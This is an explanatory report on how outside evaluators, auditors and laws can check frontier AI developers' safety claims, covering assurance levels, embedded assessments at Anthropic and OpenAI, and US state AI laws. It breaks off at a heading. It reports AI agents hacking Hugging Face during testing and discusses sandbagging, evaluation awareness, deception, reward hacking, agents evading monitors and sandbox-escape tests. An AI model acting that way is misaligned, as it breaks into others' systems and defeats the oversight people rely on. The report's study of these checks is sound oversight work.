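# Whether outsiders can check frontier AI developers' safety assessments, and who holds the check when governments are slow

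## What a safety assessment claims and what checking it involves

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Before releasing a model, the developer's staff try to judge how much harm it could do and whether its safeguards are sufficient. A safety assessment is that judgement and the evidence for it. The developer's own employees choose the tests, interpret the results, write the assessment and decide what to publish. Outside organisations contribute to parts of the work, usually by agreement with the developer. METR is involved in nearly every case. It is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk.

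To check a developer, an outsider needs three powers: to see the model and the records behind the developer's claims, to report the findings to people who can use them, and to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. In practice, different outsiders tend to hold different powers. For example, an evaluator may have considerable access under a contract that lets the developer edit the published text, while a legislator who is free to publish anything may have almost no access.

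Outside checking of safety assessments became an urgent matter in 2026. In June Anthropic wrote that its judgement on whether a new model, Claude Mythos 5, could help create novel chemical or biological weapons was "much less clear" than for earlier models. Over the summer Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken into outside organisations' systems. The office of US Representative Casar then sent Anthropic a follow-up letter listing questions it had not fully answered, including whether it could confirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. Governments had passed few binding rules by then, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

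### Framework, system card and risk report

Developers spread a safety assessment over several documents. In a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a developer states in advance which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A system card comes out with a model and contains the test results and the developer's view of how the model compares with the framework's thresholds. A periodic risk report covers the risks from all the developer's models, including unreleased ones, and from its practices. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages and revealed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

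The documents depend on each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September, places the model between two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, the card gives a one-word rating and refers the reader to the August risk report for the argument. A reader checking a single line of the card may therefore have to trace it through a second document and compare it with a threshold in a third.

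Anthropic writes all three, and it can change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to its policy since the previous edition, including updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. There may be good reasons for both changes, but "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing from one edition to the next, so an outsider has to keep track of which threshold the company was using.

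### Four kinds of check

The most familiar kind of check is to run the tests again or run better ones. This can change a model before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that developers then addressed. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a task that drew on a set of rated conceptual arguments.

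A reviewer can also examine a report's reasoning without testing the model. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, after reading an unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. These objections don't show that Anthropic's conclusion was false, only that readers had less reason to believe it than the report implied.

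METR did part of that work with nonpublic material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Auditing compliance is a separate task, in which the auditor checks whether the developer did what its framework required, such as running the prescribed tests, getting the right people to approve the release and keeping the promised safeguards running. METR said its work on Opus 5.5 was not intended to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold. The weakness of a compliance audit is that a company with an undemanding framework will pass. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors apply regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policy. They concede that auditing achieves little without meaningful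 standards.

An incident investigation works backwards from something that went wrong. METR's *Featured Research* includes one from August 2026, on how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an investigation needs records that nobody can recover by talking to the released model, and the letter from Casar's office gives a fair idea of what they are. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and Casar's office asks which models, dates and types of evaluation those runs covered, what instructions the models had received, and what their recorded reasoning contained.

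When a developer mentions outside scrutiny, the kind of check matters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a firm called Frontier Design as external evaluators before release. METR tested the model's capabilities only in AI research and did not try to assess whether the model was aligned.

### What each kind of access allows

Any customer can use a model through its public interface, either a chat window or the programming interface (API) that software uses. A tester who does so tests the model together with everything the developer has added to it, such as hidden instructions, filters and usage limits. This is a good way to check whether the safeguards hold up against a determined customer. It reveals much less about what the model can do, because when the model refuses a task, the tester can't tell whether it could have done it.

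To measure a model's ability, evaluators ask for a version without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluators need to test such a version to put an upper bound on a system's risk, since it shows what would happen if the safeguards failed. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided API access to the final model, to a "railfree" version, and to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can reveal evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into bringing out everything the model can do, so two evaluators with identical access can reach different answers.

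Deeper access covers a model's internals, which include its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the activity inside the network as it runs. It may also include permission to train the model further. Evaluators can use this access to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. They can also record a statistical signature of the model they examined and use it to confirm that customers are getting the same model.

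Employee-like access lets an evaluator examine the company as well as the model, with access comparable to that of the developer's staff who do similar risk work. The evaluator can read incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and records of how the company uses its computing power, and can interview the people who wrote them. An outsider could then learn of a model that the company uses only internally, or discover that staff routinely skip a step in the published policy.

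Developers have reason to limit deeper access, since thieves could profit from stolen weights and some records would help competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing solutions from other industries, such as having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, or using the "clean teams" that handle confidential files during a merger. They also want test environments that hide the auditor's questions from the developer, so that the developer can't train a model to pass. The technology for this is at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out PySyft, a framework from the organisation OpenMined that protects both parties' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems outside production.

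### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a check of a developer's claims and practices against relevant standards, using non-public information, and they grade audits on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole company rather than one system. The scope widens because they worry about "abstraction errors," in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. For example, a flagship product may behave well while an internal model has broader permissions, or a developer may relax a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm inside software that uses it to carry out many actions in sequence, and a developer may protect its API well but its model weights poorly.

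| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off; selected documents about that system | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents, decision records and staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
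| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Every model in full, and any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of that, plus computing hardware, tamper-evident logs and facilities at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Standard tests will reveal some dangerous abilities, and the auditor will notice glaring gaps between policy and paperwork. The auditor will probably miss abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed training runs, and anything the company conceals. The sample conclusion for this level is suitably modest, stating only that an auditor with API access found no evidence in three weeks that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.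 METR's testing of Opus 5.5, through an API over ten business days, looks like roughly AAL-1 work, at the short end for duration.

An auditor at AAL-2 relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The auditor re-runs a sample of the company's own evaluations, compares how staff made decisions with how the policy told them to, and verifies most or all of any safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). These checks should reveal sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas represent the rest and that the company is not actively lying.

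AAL-3 removes most of that reliance on good faith. The audit covers all of the company's activities, auditors watch training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the company must fund the work. Relying on the result still means trusting that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The paper acknowledges that a very sceptical party would still not rely on this level where the stakes were highest.

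AAL-4 is meant for such a party and borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites without warning and test hardware for tampering, on the assumption that a well-funded company is trying to cheat them. Cheating should succeed only through evasion techniques that nobody has thought of or unknown flaws in long-studied cryptography. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

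Brundage and colleagues currently recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, for example those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They did not think the upper two levels were feasible yet. The cost figures come with "very high uncertainty". Several of the nearly fifty authors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR, so they have some stake in the proposal. A high level also gives an auditor access to information but little else. Full reports would go to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with redacted versions for the public, but the power to stop a model would have to come from outside the audit.

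### Three judgements about Claude Opus 5.5

The system card for Opus 5.5 contains three judgements that show how far an outsider can get with each kind of access.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern the synthesis of non-novel chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. An outsider using the public interface would mostly be testing Anthropic's biological safeguards. A team of biologists with access to a version without those safeguards could set its own problems, and one convincing success might overturn Anthropic's judgement. Repeated failures would be weaker evidence, because better elicitation might have succeeded. Confirming Anthropic's reasoning is harder still. The company writes that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic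 had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. To assess this, an outsider would need to know what the weaknesses were, how Anthropic measured them, and why it thought they mattered more than the model's strengths.

Checking whether the safeguards are running everywhere also requires internal records. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, contractors' conversations with its models went without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A tester probing the public product throughout that time would probably not have found the gap, and readers know about it because Anthropic chose to publish it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited the company with revealing much that it did not have to, on the presumption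 that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the report cannot test.

On AI research, Anthropic reports that by its own measures it has seen no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its development work. This would be true if the pace had not doubled, if the doubling had not lasted, or if something other than AI had caused it, such as more staff or computing power. Through an API, an outsider can test whether the model is good enough at long research tasks to make such a doubling plausible, and METR's tests provide some evidence on this. Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its determination, but METR was not trying to verify any threshold, so this is weaker support than it sounds. An outsider cannot learn through an API how fast work moved inside Anthropic before and after the model arrived, or what else changed in the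 meantime.

Internal evidence may not settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access, and METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. The public has even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, though METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

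The rating of misalignment risk as "low" is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Anyone with an API can put the model in staged situations and see whether it deceives or oversteps its instructions. Anthropic does the same with an automated audit across thousands of simulated scenarios, on which Opus 5.5 scored better than any model tested before it. But the rating rests on eight claims in the August risk report. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Others concern whether monitoring inside the company would catch a misbehaving model in time. Behavioural tests bear on the first two, but Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes, which would weaken those tests. The risk report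 also covers the period to 15 July, so an outsider would want to know how Anthropic satisfied itself that the argument still held for a model it released in September.

Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it explained that the higher rating reflected increased uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. This suggests that incidents can raise the rating despite good scores on staged scenarios. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also calls for assessors to study a developer's internal incidents, ask whether training may be suppressing the signs of worse misalignment, and work out whether agents inside the company could cause serious harm without being caught. In March METR tried part of this by attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its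 agents. An evaluator can do this work only with the developer's permission and access to its internal systems.

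## The case for outside evaluators working inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to having outside evaluators work inside the company, which he saw as key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they announce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at his company. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

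Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, give the fullest version of the argument in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access, usually while working in the developer's offices.

### What evaluators gain by moving in

Most outside testing has gone through an API, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did. Charnock and colleagues think this misses much of the risk, because developers now use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments, and train or monitor other models. These agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may have fewer guardrails than the public versions. Some may be able to reach model weights or start training runs. How much harm an agent could do depends on its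 permissions and how quickly somebody would notice, and a tester can learn neither through an API. A developer could build a replica of its internal systems for remote testers, but the originals change constantly as staff retrain models and give them new tools, so the testers would struggle to tell whether the replica was still accurate.

Much of the evidence is also too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a main reason for letting evaluators in. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see it and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Charnock and colleagues add that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because a remote evaluator's credentials travel over the internet, and anyone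 who stole them might copy the model's weights or remove safety controls.

Outside evaluators can start working inside a company without new legislation, because this requires only a contract between the developer and the evaluator. On 15 October, just under five weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR's staff employee-like access. Evaluators already working inside a company could also investigate an incident sooner, because they would know its systems and have the legal agreements in place.

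METR's earlier work at Anthropic suggests that deeper access changes what an outsider can conclude. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research and faulted the argument. For its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data, which let it judge the risk itself. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

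The data came from METR's larger study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and saw training data, computing figures and results for unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's comparable figure was 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could still support the argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but he thinks the results from internal models rule this out. ("RSI"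 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

METR's staff still couldn't settle the figure, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the study was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators but showed well why they are useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his post.

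### The bank-examiner comparison

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report. The comparison fits the daily work quite well. A resident examiner learns how the bank runs, reads records the public never sees, and can ask about something odd the same day. Banking also has established ways of protecting secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Central Bank's inspection teams work in lockable offices with read-only access to the bank's systems, and that certain senior US examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

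The comparison with bank examiners is much weaker on authority. A bank examiner works for a public body under a statute, and the bank can't refuse the visit or choose the examiner. Anthropic invited METR, designed the levels of access, and decided what to keep off limits. Bank examiners also judge what they find against detailed rules, whereas METR relies on Anthropic's policy and its own judgement.

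International nuclear safeguards may be a closer match. States must consent to individual inspectors, who keep to agreed "strategic points" within a facility, and the state may send representatives with them. OpenAI's terms for its evaluators look fairly similar. But nuclear inspectors work under agreements between states and an international agency, and a government that turned them away would be held accountable. An AI company that ended a voluntary programme would mainly face bad publicity.

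### The seven questions to settle beforehand

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an assessment begins. They spend longest on what evaluators should examine and recommend starting with three areas of internal use.

Evaluators inside a company could, for example, check how well it monitors its internal agents. They could run agent activity through the live monitoring system to see whether it is detected, test whether a monitor still flags harmful behaviour when an agent tries to hide it, and check the catch rates that the developer reports. They could then follow the flagged cases to see whether anyone reviewed them in time to prevent harm. Catch rates can depend heavily on how the monitoring is set up. In separate research, METR found that letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

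Evaluators should also examine the controls meant to work when monitoring fails. Developers often confine agents to a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to other systems. An evaluator could instruct a capable model to try to escape the sandbox, and measure how long the company takes to notice. Evaluators could also check whether agents can obtain passwords, data or computing power that their tasks don't require.

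The remaining area is alignment. Evaluators would look for deception and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing what the trainers wanted) at many points in a model's development and use. They would also consider whether the developer's current methods are likely to work on more capable models.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have access to infrastructure, people and documents. This makes sense because evaluators can check each source against the others. An engineer may mention an assumption that nobody wrote down, and a live system may lack a safeguard that the documents describe. The developer should give evaluators anything else they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason.

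An assessment could run for a fixed period, for as long as the work takes, or continuously, and it could begin when the developer chooses, on a schedule, after an incident, or without warning. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, because developers alter their monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. They accept periodic reviews only as a stopgap.

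The last three questions cover the contract terms, what evaluators may publish, and whom they should alert to a serious problem. Charnock and colleagues want the parties to agree in advance on access, information security, independence and legal protection. They also want detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a named senior employee accountable for the company's response.

Charnock and colleagues also take developers' worries seriously. An evaluator working in the building may overhear things or hear complaints that staff have never raised with management. Escorts, company devices and waiting periods before joining a competitor would reduce the risk of leaks. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might even be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. Legal exposure is harder to limit. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One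 to hand over its own security consultant's report on a data breach. A voluntary scheme exposes only the companies that join to this legal risk, which might discourage them from joining or from granting much access. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment can't provide assurance unless it might find something embarrassing.

### Three short exercises before October

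Before Anthropic's announcement, METR had run three small exercises to test the idea of working inside a developer. It ran two of them with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit.

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. The exercise covered most of what Charnock and colleagues would want to know about whether the monitors saw the agents' activity and recognised harmful behaviour. METR's account doesn't mention any test of what happened after a monitor flagged a case.

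The next exercise followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from another non-profit at first had only two days on site, and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in total. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and used AI agents for much of the analysis, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Contact with OpenAI's staff helped, because the team could ask how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and it asked for more comprehensive transcripts when the first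 set proved too limited.

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI employees, and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so the summary METR and Redwood published on 22 October described a system that was three months out of date. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

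The reviewers found gaps in internal monitoring at both companies. Because each review took only one or two people about three weeks, these findings are good evidence that outsiders can notice what a developer's staff have missed. They are much weaker evidence about how many gaps remain.

### What evaluators may see at Anthropic and OpenAI

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October is larger. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic will consider widening its access afterwards.

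Even METR may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The architecture could matter for safety. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators check whether a new architecture gives a model more control over its written reasoning, because monitors rely on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. METR can still measure the effect by testing the model, but it may have trouble finding the cause or predicting what the next design will do.

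OpenAI named its evaluators a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November). Besides METR, they are Apollo Research, which will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers; Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it runs; and Transluce, a non-profit that studies model behaviour. OpenAI says it will give them, "based on what each evaluation needs", some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four evaluators have quite different terms. Transluce details its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for the other three in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

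| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Team size | Systems | Staff they may talk to | Who decides on further access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Six | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Staff in general, whom Anthropic encourages to share information as they would with colleagues | Anthropic, which sets the tiers |
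| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months | Six | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, evaluation results, monitoring systems | Staff on a pre-approved list; others once Apollo has involved OpenAI | OpenAI, which may withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
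| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Not specified | Not specified | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Not specified | METR sets its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The tests OpenAI uses to judge alignment after training | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | Not specified | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected evaluations; past transcripts; safety case documents | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | OpenAI; Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
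| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Not specified | Not specified | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not specified; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work | Not specified |

### Altman's pledge and the November pilots

Altman promised employee-like access, but the November pilots do not provide it. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. METR's first assessment covers one training run. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

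Other critics focused on the evaluators' contact with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. If an employee who isn't on the pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with doubts about a safeguard may well keep quiet. Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. These would be useful because staff write them for each other, whereas they know an evaluator will see the documents they prepare and the answers they give in interviews.

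OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators could ask to speak to people who were not on the list and ask the company for an official statement about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they mattered most for assessing safety claims.

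The point about standards is true, but it doesn't explain why the terms are so narrow. The AI Evaluator Forum had already outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments, METR had published its proposals, and Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month before. OpenAI had also spent some time on its own approach. Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors.

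Mowshowitz thinks the pilots are valuable and the evaluators well chosen, but he notes that OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments under the White House accord and left out Altman's pledge. The accord asks for independent assessments of safety controls, which is easier to satisfy than the pledge. He hopes OpenAI will treat the pilots as a bridge to the fuller arrangement. Transluce's agreement offers some sign of this, as it includes an intention to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though the two sides have not settled the details.

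Some of the criticism goes too far. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, counts the company's power to approve individual evaluators against their independence. In Transluce's case, OpenAI may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as most companies would want to do before giving someone access to unreleased models. It would be more worrying if OpenAI used the power to reject people it expected to be critical. The pilots also go further than OpenAI's earlier exercises in some respects. Apollo will have six people for four months and can study training checkpoints and the data used to train them, whereas the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack could not query the model.

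### Whether six people are enough

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He would rather have the arrangement than not, but he expects six people with that much material to read, who are also designing their own tests, to spend most of their time keeping up. He has seen security auditors report real problems in the areas they had time to reach while the rest went unexamined. He also thinks Anthropic compares poorly with banking, because large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of examined process to build on.

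METR's recent work gives a rough idea of how much six people can do. The study of research acceleration took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. At that rate, six people working on nothing else could finish perhaps ten such studies in a year. That would be enough to look closely at several of the areas Charnock and colleagues list, but hardly enough to monitor all of them continuously, as they recommend.

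More money might not solve this quickly, because few organisations are qualified and any staff they send to a developer must give up other work, such as testing models before release. AI agents can read far more than people can, but Greenblatt's experience suggests that someone still has to check their output. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time, and they expect that developers will need to involve several organisations as the subjects become broader and more technical.

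Krell's objection applies most strongly to claims that a company is safe. A serious flaw is worth knowing about however little else the evaluators examined, but if six people report finding nothing, a reader needs to know how much they examined. A small team can partly make up for its size by choosing subjects the company can't predict, because staff then have a reason to keep everything in order. METR's terms at Anthropic seem broad enough to allow this. At OpenAI, each evaluator agreed on its subject with the company before starting, so staff knew in advance which parts of their work the evaluators would examine.

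## The case for a check backed by law

OpenAI's evaluators could examine only what OpenAI had agreed to show them. Supporters of a legal check regard this dependence as the basic weakness of voluntary schemes. Under such a scheme, a developer can refuse to admit evaluators, send them away later, or withhold documents they ask for. The companies' own safety frameworks keep these options open by letting the developer judge when outside evaluation is appropriate or feasible. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, which provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which promises them "when available and feasible".

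Charnock and colleagues cite US laws that send inspectors into nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and banks without an invitation. They also want AI evaluators' most serious concerns to go to a government body when a company's governance has failed to deal with them.

California's governor signed SB 813, a law on AI auditors written by state senator Jerry McNerney. When the governor signed it, McNerney said that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

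### Private auditors or government testers

A legislature can back the check either by making developers hire private auditors and regulating those auditors, or by paying government staff to test the models.

The idea of using private auditors draws heavily on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that legislators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government monitors the results and can revoke a licence.

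The scheme depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. It can do this for road accidents, which happen often enough for a lenient regulator's clients to show a worse record. It is much harder for the catastrophes that frontier developers worry about. Until one happened, a lenient regulator and a strict one could both report that no client's model had helped anyone build a biological weapon. So the government would have to judge the private regulators by their methods, which takes the expertise it was trying to do without.

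Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, both non-profit and commercial, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for skill, capacity and speed.

Government testers have some advantages that private firms would struggle to match. They don't depend on the developer for their income. They can hold security clearances, which matters when a test concerns nuclear or biological weapons and the right answers are secret. But the state has to compete for them with the companies whose models they test.

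### The laws and their penalties

Most of the laws passed so far concern what developers must publish. The table shows what outside checking each law adds.

| Law | Whom it binds | Outside checking | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published framework covering the use of third parties; a report with each new model on how far outside evaluators were involved | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
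| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same framework and reports as in California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar framework and reports, plus an annual independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation | State criteria for auditors; no duty on developers | Criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of designation |
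| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling a covered AI audit | Registration and standards of independence | January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Risk evaluation by the provider; testing by the European Commission if it chooses | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

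California and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's SB 53 covers incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

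SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to third-party assessment, but doesn't require them to use any. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the California Legislature's analysis of the bill puts the penalty for not doing so at up to $1 million per violation. A company that skips a test it promised in its framework is therefore breaking the law. But the state can only penalize violations it finds out about, and SB 53 doesn't assign anyone outside the company to look for them.

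### The Illinois audit

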